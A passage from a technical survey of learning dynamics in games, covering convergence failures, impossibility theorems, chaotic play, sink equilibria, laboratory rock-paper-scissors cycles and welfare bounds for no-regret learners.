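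Fictitious play is deterministic and so isn't a no-regret rule, but Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that its averages also converge in zero-sum games. However, Daskalakis and Pan show that when each player has n actions and ties are broken unfavourably, the error after t rounds may shrink only as fast as t^(−1/n). With ten actions, cutting the error to a tenth could take ten billion times as many rounds.

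Play itself may never settle even when the averages do. Take matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, and let p and q be the probabilities with which the agents show heads. Under the replicator dynamic,

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(4q − 2) and dq/dt = −q(1 − q)(4p − 2)

The product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) therefore never changes. It is 1/16 at the equilibrium, where p = q = ½, and smaller everywhere else, so agents that start away from the equilibrium circle it forever without reaching it. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists several rules that do bring play itself to equilibrium in zero-sum games, including optimistic mirror descent, a relative of the Optimistic Hedge method mentioned earlier.

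Fictitious play also converges in two-player games where one player has only two actions. Any cycle in these games has four cells, and Biggar and Papadimitriou calculate that in continuous time every lap of such a cycle takes equally long, so a single lap has less and less effect on the average. This does not hold for longer cycles. In *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Krishna and Sjöström (1995) prove that fictitious play generally cannot converge by cycling to a mixed equilibrium in which both players use more than two actions.

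Self-interested learners can fail to settle even when they share an interest in coordinating. In *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, Foster and Young found coordination games in which fictitious play never settles. If the agents in these games eventually forget old rounds and occasionally act at random, they coordinate in the long run with probability one.

### Learning without the other agents' payoffs

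Under both fictitious play and the replicator dynamic, an agent responds to what the others do but never uses their payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call such learning rules uncoupled. In symbols, an uncoupled rule has the form

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ)

where x is the joint policy and uᵢ is agent i's own payoff function. Agents whose utilities are private have to learn in this way. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no uncoupled rule guarantees convergence to Nash equilibrium, even among games that each have only one equilibrium. They do not assume that agents try to improve their payoffs. F can be any smooth function, however clever or strange, as long as it leaves out the other agents' payoffs.

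One of their proofs uses a game with three agents in a circle, each with two actions. Agent 1 wants to do the opposite of agent 2, agent 2 the opposite of agent 3, and agent 3 the opposite of agent 1. If agent i succeeds, it gets aᵢ, a number close to 1, for using its first action and 1 for using its second. In equilibrium, agent 1 has to randomize so that agent 3 is indifferent between its two actions, so agent 1 plays its own first action with probability a₃/(1 + a₃). Agent 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on agent 3's payoffs and not on its own.

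Now suppose that every aᵢ is exactly 1, so that in equilibrium everybody mixes evenly. Agents 2 and 3 are doing so, but agent 1 is slightly off, at 0.52. The proof goes on as follows:

1. In a neighbouring game with a₃ ≈ 1.083 and all other payoffs unchanged, this joint policy is the equilibrium. A convergent rule has to stay still there, so agent 1 does not move.
2. Agent 1's own payoffs are the same in both games. An uncoupled rule therefore makes agent 1 do the same thing in both, and it does not move in the original game either.
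3. By symmetry, no agent ever corrects its own small error while the other two are at one half.
4. Close to the equilibrium, a matrix describes how small errors grow or shrink. Step 3 puts zeros all along its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. For errors to die out, every eigenvalue would need a negative real part, which is impossible if the sum is zero.

Hart and Mas-Colell suggest that zero-sum and potential games are exceptions because an agent's own payoffs in these games contain information about the other agents' payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, for instance, an agent that knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's.

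The theorem applies to smooth, deterministic rules in which the next move depends only on the current joint policy. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies uncoupled rules with randomness, and Milionis and colleagues note that some of these reach approximate equilibria almost surely. Hart and Mas-Colell wrote in 2003 that the general methods then known were variants of exhaustive search, so reaching equilibrium this way may take a lot of searching. Uncoupled agents can also reach correlated equilibria, as the results on swap regret show. The theorem does not apply when agents can see one another's payoffs, as in Brafman and Tennenholtz's scheme.

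### An impossibility theorem for all deterministic dynamics

Milionis and colleagues dropped the restriction to uncoupled rules. They allow any continuous, deterministic rule that turns the current joint policy into the next one with no memory of earlier ones. The rule may use everybody's payoffs and any amount of computation. They prove that for some games no such rule converges to the Nash equilibria, under a specific technical definition of convergence.

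In two dimensions, a continuous process more or less either comes to rest or cycles. In higher dimensions it can be chaotic, so mathematicians needed a broader definition of cycling. A point is **chain recurrent** if, for every ε > 0, one can start there and return in finitely many steps, each of which follows the dynamics for a while and then jumps a distance of less than ε. Milionis and colleagues compare the jumps to a computer's rounding errors, manipulated by an adversary to make the process appear to return to its start. Resting points and points on ordinary cycles are chain recurrent, and so are points on some paths that never quite close.

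The mathematician Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that some quantity always falls steadily as the process runs outside the chain recurrent set, so every path eventually approaches the set. Milionis and colleagues therefore say that a dynamic converges to the Nash equilibria if its chain recurrent points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

Their counterexample is a game that Kohlberg and Mertens introduced in 1986:

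| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are pure equilibria. In order, they are Top–Left, Top–Right, Middle–Right, Middle–Centre, Bottom–Centre and Bottom–Left. Each differs from the next, and the last from the first, in one agent's action. That agent is indifferent between the two actions, so every mixture of the two equilibria is also an equilibrium. Between Top–Left and Top–Right, for example, the column agent gets 1 however it mixes Left and Right, and Top remains a best response throughout. The equilibria therefore form a closed six-sided loop in the four-dimensional space of joint policies.

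The proof compares the shape of the loop with the shape of the space of joint policies. Suppose that some dynamic had exactly the loop as its chain recurrent set. Because the loop is in one piece, every starting point would have to flow towards it. Conley's theory assigns an algebraic object, now called the Conley index, to any set that attracts its surroundings. For sets like these, the index counts pieces and holes. A set that attracts the entire space must have the same index as the space. The loop and the space are each in one piece, but only the loop has a hole, so their indices differ. Hence the loop cannot attract the entire space, which contradicts the assumption. A flat disc is a simpler example of the same obstacle. A smooth flow can push almost every point of the disc out to the rim, but at least one point must remain inside.

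Accepting approximate equilibria does not remove the obstacle. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by switching. Including these equilibria thickens the loop into a tube. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, Milionis and colleagues computed that the hole stays open up to at least ε = 0.09. It closes before ε reaches 0.12. The hole also remains under small changes to the payoffs, so the result covers a set of games with positive measure, not just one unusually balanced game.

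This extension is weaker than it sounds because it requires the chain recurrent points to be exactly the set of approximate equilibria. A dynamic that took every starting point to a single exact equilibrium would not meet this requirement, since it would leave out the other approximate equilibria. Almost all games near the counterexample have only finitely many exact equilibria, and Milionis and colleagues also show that suitable dynamics converge to those equilibria.

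*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Piliouras, 2026) finds a similar obstacle in games where agents choose from a continuous range and can check only for small improvements. The example is a zero-sum game with quadratic payoffs whose local equilibria form a six-sided loop and one separate point. No continuous, deterministic dynamic that rests at all of these equilibria can make the whole set a stable attractor for every starting point. Being zero-sum therefore does less to ensure stable learning when a player's payoff is not concave in that player's own action.

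### Convergent rules that nobody can compute

In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras showed how much the impossibility theorem depends on its assumptions. Two of the three researchers had helped to prove the theorem.

One assumption is that the game is degenerate. A two-player game is degenerate if some mixed strategy that uses k actions has more than k pure best responses. In the game of Kohlberg and Mertens, all three columns are best responses to the single action Middle. Such ties are numerical coincidences, and almost all games have none.

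The other is the strong definition of convergence. Suppose the agents pick one equilibrium z in advance and move towards it in a straight line, stopping if they meet another equilibrium on the way. Play then converges to an equilibrium from every starting point in every game. Yet this rule fails the chain recurrence test in the degenerate game. One can make a tiny jump off the far side of the loop, follow the dynamics across the middle to z, and then return along the loop in tiny jumps, because every point on the loop is at rest. The points in the middle are therefore chain recurrent, although they are not equilibria. Milionis and colleagues summarised their theorem as showing that, under any dynamic, some starting points never end up at an equilibrium, which is not true in the ordinary sense of "end up".

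For non-degenerate games, some dynamics pass even the strong test. One example moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium, slowing as the agents' possible gains from switching shrink. Biggar and colleagues also construct a family of dynamics that uses several equilibria. Non-degenerate games always have an odd number of equilibria. When there are three, the construction puts a wall through the middle one. Joint policies on the wall move to the middle equilibrium, and those on either side move to the equilibrium on their side. Near the wall, the motion changes gradually between these directions so that it stays continuous.

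Neither approach is a plausible way to learn, because someone has to know the equilibria before learning starts. A designer who knows them has to decide which one the agents should reach, rather than accept whatever self-interest produces.

Biggar and colleagues make this objection precise by considering how long a single step takes to compute. They call a dynamic locally tractable if an algorithm can compute the next step from any joint policy in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. Every familiar rule, including the replicator dynamic, has this property. Their **Impossibility Conjecture** is that if a locally tractable dynamic converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD. PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium, and few computer scientists believe that P = PPAD, which would mean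 that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve all of them.

The conjecture does not follow from the known difficulty of finding equilibria. A dynamic could be cheap at every step and still need exponentially many steps to arrive, so its existence would not provide a fast algorithm. Biggar and colleagues prove three partial results:

- **Straight-line dynamics.** If these were locally tractable, then P = PPAD. One step reveals a line on which the equilibrium lies, and Biggar and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for finding an equilibrium on a given line.
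- **Dynamics with walls.** If these were locally tractable, then NP = RP, so that fast randomised algorithms could solve a huge range of problems believed to be hard. The reason is that they would reveal whether a game has more than one equilibrium. With a single equilibrium, every step points straight at it. With several, the blending makes almost every step point slightly off target.
- **Dynamics with a progress measure.** Suppose that a locally tractable dynamic comes with a score that is also easy to compute and that improves at every step until play reaches equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium would then be a matter of local search, the kind of problem where one keeps making improvements until none is left. This would imply PPAD = CLS, another equality that most researchers consider false.

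*Bellman-Local Lyapunov Barriers for Exact Stationary Nash Learning*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, extends the last of these results to stochastic games.

In that paper's setting, two players play a game with changing states, and a learning rule can use the exact value of every state and the exact gain from every deviation. Even with this information, the existence of an easily computed rule with an easily computed progress measure would imply the same unlikely equality.

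The full conjecture remains open, and Biggar and colleagues explain why the obvious way to prove it will not work. They imagine a contest in which Alice claims to have a convergent dynamic for some game and Bob tries to extract an equilibrium from it. Bob may name a polynomial number of joint policies, and Alice tells him the next step from each. If Bob could always succeed, a convergent dynamic would give a fast algorithm for finding equilibria, and the conjecture would be true.

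But Alice has a winning strategy unless P = PPAD. She answers every question with a tiny step of a standard learning rule that Bob could have computed himself, so he learns nothing. Afterwards she describes a dynamic that matches her answers very close to the points he asked about and moves straight toward an equilibrium everywhere else. A proof of the conjecture would therefore have to depend on how a dynamic computes its steps, not only on the steps themselves.

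## What can be predicted when play does not settle

The third premise of the argument from unpredictability is that when learning does not settle, the utility each agent ends up with is hard to predict. Shapley's game and the other counterexamples show that learning can fail to settle, but a designer also needs to know how often this happens and what is still predictable when it does.

### How common unsettled play is

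Researchers estimate this by drawing payoffs at random and studying how agents would learn. In the smallest games, with two agents and two actions each, all that matters is which action each agent prefers against each action of the other. These four preferences can combine in 16 ways, and Pangallo and colleagues find that two of them produce a cycle like the one in matching pennies, with no pure equilibrium. If all payoffs are drawn independently, one game in eight is of this type. Agents that adapt quickly cycle or behave in a mildly chaotic way in these games, and go straight to a pure equilibrium in the others.

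Larger games behave worse. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two agents with 50 actions each. Their learning rule is exponential weights with a fading memory. Agent i keeps a score Qᵢ(a) for each action a and updates it by

Qᵢ(a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(a) + (expected payoff of a against the other agent's current strategy)

It then plays action a with probability proportional to exp(β Qᵢ(a)). The parameter α is the share of the past that the agent forgets at each step, and β is how strongly it responds to differences in score. The third parameter, Γ, is the correlation between the two agents' payoffs, which is −1 in a zero-sum game and 0 when the payoffs are unrelated.

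Learning settled when the game was close to zero-sum and the agents had short memories. When payoffs were unrelated and memories were long, it typically ended in cycles or chaos. In the most chaotic runs, an action's probability could fall as low as 10⁻⁷² and later rise until the agent played that action most of the time. Galla and Farmer say that the values of α and β that best describe people in experiments may lie near or inside the unstable region, although most of those experiments used games with few actions.

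Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the study to more players. Ten players with ten actions each would need a payoff table of 100 billion numbers, so they simulated only two to five players, with 50, 12, 6 and 4 actions respectively, and ran each setting from 500 random starting points. For larger games they used methods from statistical physics to calculate where learning stops settling. When p players have unrelated payoffs and very many actions, learning settles only if

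α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where e ≈ 2.718 and payoffs are scaled to make games of different sizes comparable. The threshold is 1.65 for two players, 4.95 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. Agents with α/β = 3 would settle in a group of four but not in a group of five. As the number of players grows, the unstable region takes over all competitive games (those with Γ below 0). When payoffs are positively correlated, long memories lead to several possible resting points instead of chaos.

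Even where these agents settle, they need not reach a Nash equilibrium. Once play settles, each score equals the action's payoff divided by α, so the agent plays each action with a probability proportional to exp((β/α) × payoff). If β/α is 1 and the payoffs of two actions differ by 1, the agent still picks the worse action 27% of the time. Short memories stabilise play partly by making agents respond less to their payoffs.

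### Why most large games can also look easy

Other researchers have reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, studied agents that take turns switching to a pure best response. About 63% of large random games have at least one pure equilibrium. Whether the agents find it depends almost entirely on who moves when:

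| Share of random games in which play reaches a pure equilibrium | Two players, 50 actions each | Very many players |
|---|---|---|
| Players move in a fixed order | about 25% | close to 0% |
| A random player moves each time | about 25% | about 63% |

With two players, the order of moves makes no difference, because a player who moves twice in a row repeats its action. The share is then roughly √(π/m) for m actions. With more players, a fixed order traps play in a cycle, while a random order eventually lets a different player move and end the cycle. In simulations, the share under random order was already close to 63% with three players.

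Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, proved a general result for games without ties and with many more players than actions per player. Among such games that have a pure equilibrium, the share in which an adaptive process can fail to reach one shrinks exponentially with the number of players. In each round of this process, every agent either switches to its best response or, with some fixed probability, repeats its last action. The agents need to know only their own preferences and what everyone did in the last round.

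The proof relies on the number of best-response moves into and out of each joint action. With n players, a joint action can change in n directions, one for each player. When n is large, a typical joint action has many best-response moves leading into it and many leading out, so play can get from nearly any joint action to nearly any other, and from there to the equilibria. Nearly all of these games contain cycles, but best-response moves also lead out of them.

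This does not contradict the findings on chaos, because the studies differ in four ways:

- **The games.** Johnston and colleagues leave out games without a pure equilibrium, which are about 37% of large random games. Agents that play only pure best responses can never settle in those.
- **The learners.** Their agents make random jumps between pure actions. The agents in the chaos studies adjust probabilities smoothly and deterministically, so no random event knocks them out of a cycle.
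- **The test.** For competitive games, Sanders and colleagues count learning as settled only if every starting point leads to the same resting point. A game with two pure equilibria fails that test even if play always stops at one of them.
- **The time allowed.** Johnston and colleagues prove that play arrives eventually, without saying when. Thirty agents with two actions each have over a billion joint actions, and typically only a few of these are equilibria.

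Their result does not always predict which equilibrium play will reach. About 42% of large random games with a pure equilibrium have more than one. When players far outnumber actions, play in nearly all of these games can reach any of the equilibria from any joint action that is not an equilibrium, so which one it reaches depends on chance.

### What chaos does to prediction

Chaos can arise even when two agents choose between two roads. In an example from Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, the first road costs each driver 0.25 times the number of drivers on it, and the second costs 0.35 times that number. Both drivers use exponential weights with the same very high learning rate and start with the same probability x of taking the first road, so they stay identical. Their update is simplest in terms of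 the log-odds ℓ = ln(x / (1 − x)):

ℓₜ₊₁ = ℓₜ + 18 − 24xₜ

Play stays constant only at x = 0.75, where the two roads have the same expected cost. Elsewhere, both drivers switch at once to the road with the lower expected cost, which raises its cost above the other road's, so they switch back. Near 0.75, each round multiplies a small deviation from it by about −3.5, so play moves away from the equilibrium.

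Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that a process like this one has cycles of every length if some starting value falls twice in a row and then returns to at least where it began. It also has an uncountable set of starting points whose paths never settle into a cycle and repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again. This process meets the condition because 0.9997 leads to 0.893, then 0.213, then 0.99999.

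Small errors in measuring the current value of x therefore make later forecasts unreliable. If one pair of drivers starts at x = 0.600 and another at 0.601, their paths stay within 0.02 of each other for nine rounds. But after 14 rounds, the first pair takes the first road with probability 0.98 and the second pair with probability 0.30. Measuring x more precisely extends the forecast by only a few rounds.

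The average is much easier to predict. Adding up the update over T rounds and rearranging gives

average of x = 0.75 − (ℓ_T − ℓ₀) / (24T)

Since ℓ stays within fixed bounds, the last term shrinks to zero and the average approaches the equilibrium value. After the 14 rounds above, the two averages are already 0.74 and 0.75.

*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a large population of drivers who start differently and learn at different speeds, each road's average share of traffic and average cost approach their equilibrium values. This is true both when play converges, which happens if everyone learns slowly, and when it becomes chaotic, which happens if everyone learns fast enough and the roads have different costs. However, the averages for one type of driver can end up at other values, and the drivers'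 total cost depends on how widely traffic swings around its average.

Chaos in this example depends on the exact learning rule. The drivers multiply an action's probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of its cost. Palaiopanos and colleagues compare this with multiplying the probability by 1 − ε × cost, which is nearly the same for small ε. With the second rule, play settles in every congestion game, even at the learning rate that produces chaos under the first. A designer who can choose the learning rule can therefore sometimes avoid chaos.

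The dimension of chaotic play, roughly the number of quantities that vary independently, also affects how far ahead anyone can forecast it. In low-dimensional chaos, an observer can forecast by finding past moments that resemble the present and seeing what came next. In high-dimensional chaos, close matches are too rare to find with any reasonable amount of data. Galla and Farmer conjecture that this makes some games unlearnable, whatever learning rule the agents use. They still found a statistical pattern in the chaotic runs, where calm periods alternated with bursts of large changes in payoffs, as in financial markets.

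### Preference graphs and sink equilibria

Some predictions need only the order in which agents rank their options. The **preference graph** of a game has one node for each pure joint action. An arrow joins two nodes if they differ in only one agent's action, and it points to the node that agent prefers. If the agent is indifferent, arrows run both ways.

A **sink equilibrium** is a set of nodes that no arrow leaves and in which every node can reach every other by following arrows. A pure equilibrium without ties is a sink equilibrium with a single node. Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium, because a path that keeps following arrows must eventually enter a set it can't leave.

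Hart and Mas-Colell's game, in which each of three agents in a circle wants to differ from the next, makes a good example. Let each agent get 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. With actions 0 and 1, the label 100 means that agent 1 plays 1 and the others play 0. The graph has eight nodes:

| Joint action | Who gains by switching | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | All three | 100, 010, 001 |
| 100 | Agent 2 | 110 |
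| 110 | Agent 1 | 010 |
| 010 | Agent 3 | 011 |
| 011 | Agent 2 | 001 |
| 001 | Agent 1 | 101 |
| 101 | Agent 3 | 100 |
| 111 | All three | 011, 101, 110 |

The six middle rows form a cycle with no exit, and this cycle is the only sink equilibrium. No arrow leads to 000 or 111, so agents that switch one at a time leave these joint actions immediately and never return. In the Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each agent chooses between the two actions with equal probability, so all three choose the same action a quarter of the time.

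Sink equilibria describe single switches between pure actions, whereas many learners change all their probabilities gradually and simultaneously. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) examined how well the graph describes such learners. An attractor is a smallest set of joint policies that draws in all play starting near it. Biggar and Shames had proved that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink equilibrium and conjectured that each contains exactly one.

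Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved the conjecture by constructing games in which one attractor contains two sink equilibria. When two agents shift their probabilities at the same time, they can drift into mixtures that include joint actions outside the sink equilibrium, and play can then reach another sink equilibrium. The graph may therefore show two outcomes where smooth learning has only one. The conjectured correspondence holds in several classes of games, including zero-sum and potential games.

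### Testing whether a cycle is stable

A cycle in the graph helps predict play only if learners follow it. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) give a test for this under best-response dynamics, the continuous-time version of fictitious play. They call a cycle stable if play that starts anywhere in some region follows the cycle and approaches the same long-run pattern.

The test tracks the total payoff that each action would have earned so far. While the agents stay at one joint action, these totals grow at constant rates. An agent switches when the total of another action catches up with that of its current one, and the time until the switch is a linear function of the totals. One full lap of the cycle therefore multiplies the list of totals by a fixed matrix. The test then finds the matrix's largest eigenvalue and the list of totals that a lap multiplies by that eigenvalue. The cycle is stable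 if the eigenvalue is greater than 1 and larger in absolute value than all the others, and if agents starting from that list visit the cycle's joint actions in order, staying at each for a positive time. The calculation takes polynomial time.

In the circle game, one can find the growth factor without a matrix. Agent 2 starts playing 1 when play arrives at 110. For agent 2, action 1 builds up a lead over action 0 during the stays at 110 and 010, until agent 3 switches. The lead then shrinks at the same rate, so agent 2 switches back after a stay at 011 as long as the previous two combined. The same reasoning applies to the other agents. The stays could therefore last 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, and each lap is eventually about 18 times as long as the one before. Anyone who has timed two stays can predict the next joint action and when play will reach it.

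The test also applies to the replicator dynamic, because the same cycles are stable under both rules. As the totals grow, the gaps between them grow too, and exponential weights put nearly all the probability on the action with the highest total. Agents then behave almost identically under the two rules.

Some cycles can be predicted without calculation. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that every cycle that is a sink equilibrium attracts play under the replicator dynamic, regardless of the number of agents or the exact sizes of the payoffs. A designer can therefore predict such a cycle knowing only how the agents rank their options. The result covers both Shapley's game and the circle game. Stable cycles that are not sink equilibria may be harder to find. Biggar and Papadimitriou show how to check a proposed cycle quickly, but it is not known whether there is a fast way to find one.

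### Predicting which sink equilibrium play reaches

When a game has several sink equilibria, a forecast has to give the probability of reaching each one. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) calculates these probabilities from a probability distribution over starting points. It models learning as a random walk on the preference graph, where the probability of each improving switch is proportional to the switching agent's gain. This walk approximates a noisy version of the replicator dynamic near pure joint actions when the noise is small.

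For the two commuters with a weight of 0.7 on cost, the sink equilibria are a shared taxi and a shared train journey. If X takes the taxi and Y takes the train, X gains 4.5 by switching to the train, and Y gains 2.5 by switching to the taxi. The walk therefore ends with both on the train with probability 4.5/7, or 64%, and in the taxi with probability 36%. If all four joint actions are equally likely at the start, the probabilities are 57% for the train and 43% for the taxi, although both commuters prefer the taxi.

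Hakim and colleagues give an algorithm for play that starts from pure joint actions, with a running time that grows at most as the 4/3 power of the number of arrows. Ties are the difficult part, because the walk moves between equally good options extremely slowly. When agents may start from mixed strategies, Hakim and colleagues estimate the odds by simulating play from many random starting points.

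The time needed to find the sink equilibria is nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table, which can be enormous. With 30 agents and two actions each, the table has about 32 billion entries. If each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and those of two neighbours, 240 numbers describe the same game. Computing the sink equilibria of games described this way, known as graphical games, is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and researchers believe the hardest of these problems take exponential time. The same is true for other compact descriptions, including games written as trees of successive moves. Large multi-agent systems usually have compact descriptions, so even this coarse forecast may be infeasible to compute for them.

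### Cycles in the laboratory

People's play also cycles, though less neatly than the theory predicts. In *Cycle frequency in standard rock-paper-scissors games*, Xu, Zhou and Wang (2013) had twelve groups of six people play the game repeatedly. The mix of throws in each group kept rotating, completing a cycle about once every 34 or 35 rounds.

A cycle can also be used to predict average play. In Shapley's game, the averages keep swinging because each cycle takes much longer than the last. If agents give less weight to older rounds, the averages can settle, though not necessarily at the Nash equilibrium. In 2009, Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins proposed the point where they settle, called the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP), as a prediction for games with unstable equilibria.

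*Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2010) reports an experiment with two versions of rock-paper-scissors, each with a fourth action called Dumb. In both versions, people play Dumb half the time at the Nash equilibrium. In the version where that equilibrium is unstable, the TASP predicts that they never play it. When the equilibrium was unstable and the stakes were high, people played Dumb less often than in the other conditions, as learning theory predicts, but the rate was still far above zero.

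In *Cycles and instability in a rock–paper–scissors population game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2014) let groups of eight people adjust their choices continuously. Their choices cycled clearly when the software made them adjust slowly, and more erratically when they could change instantly. Cycles were weak or absent when everyone moved simultaneously in separate rounds. The Nash equilibrium predicted average play fairly well, and the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP) captured some patterns that the equilibrium missed.

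### How much of the third premise survives

The third premise holds for only some kinds of unsettled play. In high-dimensional chaos, nobody can forecast what an agent will do or earn many rounds ahead. In a large game with a compact description, finding out which joint actions keep recurring may take too long. But *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023) cites evidence that cycles of best responses in a game predict when six learning rules will fail to converge, so a designer can often anticipate the failure. When the outcome is a short stable cycle, the designer also knows which joint actions will occur and in what order.

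Total utility can be predictable even when behaviour is not. At every point of the cycle in the circle game, two agents succeed and one fails. An observer who has lost track of the timing can't tell which agent is failing, but still knows that the group's total payoff is 2.

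## How well off unsettled play leaves the agents

Total utility stays constant in the circle game's cycle, but even when it varies, a designer may be able to put a lower limit on it. Researchers in this area usually measure total utility as the sum of the agents' utilities, W(a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(a) for a joint action a, which is one of many possible social welfare functions.

### A bound that needs no equilibrium

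The **price of anarchy** is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 6/2 = 3. Tim Roughgarden identified a condition, called smoothness, under which the same kind of bound also applies to no-regret learners, whether or not they settle into an equilibrium.

Let a* be a joint action with the highest possible welfare, OPT. A game with non-negative payoffs is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every joint action a,

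Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) ≥ λ · OPT − μ · W(a)

To find the left-hand side, let one agent switch to its part of the optimum while the others stay where they are, and note what that agent gets. Then do the same for every other agent and add up the results. The condition means that when welfare is low, agents that switch alone to their part of the optimum do fairly well. The bound follows in four steps:

1. An agent's average regret Rᵢ(T) compares its record with every fixed action, including aᵢ*. Its average payoff is therefore at least (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢᵗ) − Rᵢ(T).
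2. Adding this up over all agents gives a lower limit on average welfare W̄, namely (1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢᵗ) − Σᵢ Rᵢ(T).
3. Smoothness applies in every round, so W̄ ≥ λ · OPT − μ · W̄ − Σᵢ Rᵢ(T).
4. Moving μ · W̄ to the left and dividing by 1 + μ gives W̄ ≥ [λ · OPT − Σᵢ Rᵢ(T)] / (1 + μ).

As the regrets vanish, average welfare rises to at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimum. No agent has to know or play a*, and play does not have to converge. With Optimistic Hedge, or the learning rules in *Cautious Optimism* (2025), any shortfall from this bound shrinks almost in proportion to 1/T. For agents that minimise costs, *Prediction-Aware Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives a matching result for games whose costs depend on changing circumstances.

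For example, two food vans might choose each day between a square with 200 customers and a side street with 100. Vans in the same place split the customers. The optimum puts one van in each place and serves 300 customers. If both are in the square, they serve 200. The van assigned to the square in the optimum would get 100 by staying, and the other would get 100 by moving to the street. These add up to 200, which is more than the optimal total minus the current total, 300 − 200 = 100. The same check works for the other joint actions, so the game is smooth with λ = μ = 1. No-regret vans will therefore serve at least 150 customers a day on average, however erratically they move. The worst equilibrium, with both in the square, serves 200.

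The vans are an example of a valid-utility game. *Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, 2005) includes facility location, market sharing and some auctions in this class. In these games, extra activity never lowers welfare but has diminishing returns, each agent gets at least what its participation adds to welfare, and the payoffs never total more than the welfare. These properties give λ = μ = 1 in general, so no-regret learners achieve at least half the optimal welfare.

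Smoothness gives only a weak guarantee in a social dilemma. At mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that switches alone to cooperation gets 0. The smoothness condition is then 0 ≥ 6λ − 2μ, so μ must be at least 3λ and the guaranteed fraction of the optimum is below one third. The optimum is 6, so the guarantee is less than 2, the total payoff under mutual defection. The bound also applies to Nash equilibria, because no agent has regret there, so it can never guarantee more than the worst equilibrium provides.

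The derivation also assumes a fixed game. If payoffs change over time, the best single action in hindsight may be a poor benchmark. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) studies agents that do as well as a benchmark that can change its action a limited number of times. Allowing more changes does not improve worst-case welfare in a fixed game, but it can raise the fraction of optimal welfare that agents are guaranteed in a changing one.

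### A cycle that beats the only equilibrium

A welfare bound for every no-regret rule has to cover strange ones too. Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* that one can contrive no-regret rules whose average play converges to any correlated equilibrium, including the worst. They also built a game in which agents using an ordinary rule, the replicator dynamic, do far better than in any equilibrium.

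The game is a lopsided version of the circle game. Three agents each show heads or tails, and each wants to differ from the agent before it, with agent 3 coming before agent 1. Succeeding with heads pays 1, while succeeding with tails pays a larger amount M. With M = 9, an agent's payoffs are:

| | Previous agent shows heads | Previous agent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent shows heads** | 0 | 1 |
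| **Agent shows tails** | 9 | 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, each agent shows heads with probability 0.1. An agent then expects 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from heads and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 from tails, so it cannot gain by changing its strategy. The three agents' expected total is 2.7. It is low because all three show tails 73% of the time and get nothing. Whenever the three do not all match, exactly one agent succeeds with heads and one with tails, for a total of 10. Expected welfare is therefore 10 times the probability that they do not all match, and its maximum is 10. The price of anarchy is 10/2.7, or about 3.7.

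Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for M of at least 7, the replicator dynamic approaches the cycle through the six outcomes with the maximum total, unless all three agents start with exactly the same probability of heads. Let xᵢ be agent i's probability of showing heads. Their proof first shows that welfare rises whenever it is at or below the equilibrium level, except at the equilibrium itself. Once welfare is above that level, they track the product P of xᵢ⁹(1 − xᵢ) over the three agents, which changes at the rate

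dP/dt = 10P(2.7 − W)

P therefore shrinks towards zero, so play approaches the edge of the space of joint policies, where at least one agent plays a pure strategy. A longer argument then shows that play goes around the six outcomes. If the agents start with identical probabilities, those probabilities stay identical and converge to the equilibrium, where the total is 2.7. Any small difference between the agents grows and leads them away from the equilibrium.

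The cycle is also the game's only sink equilibrium, so Biggar and Papadimitriou's theorem implies that it attracts nearby play for smaller values of M too.

### Nine for one agent and nothing for another

The total of 10 is split very unevenly at each outcome. Writing H for heads and T for tails, the cycle runs as follows:

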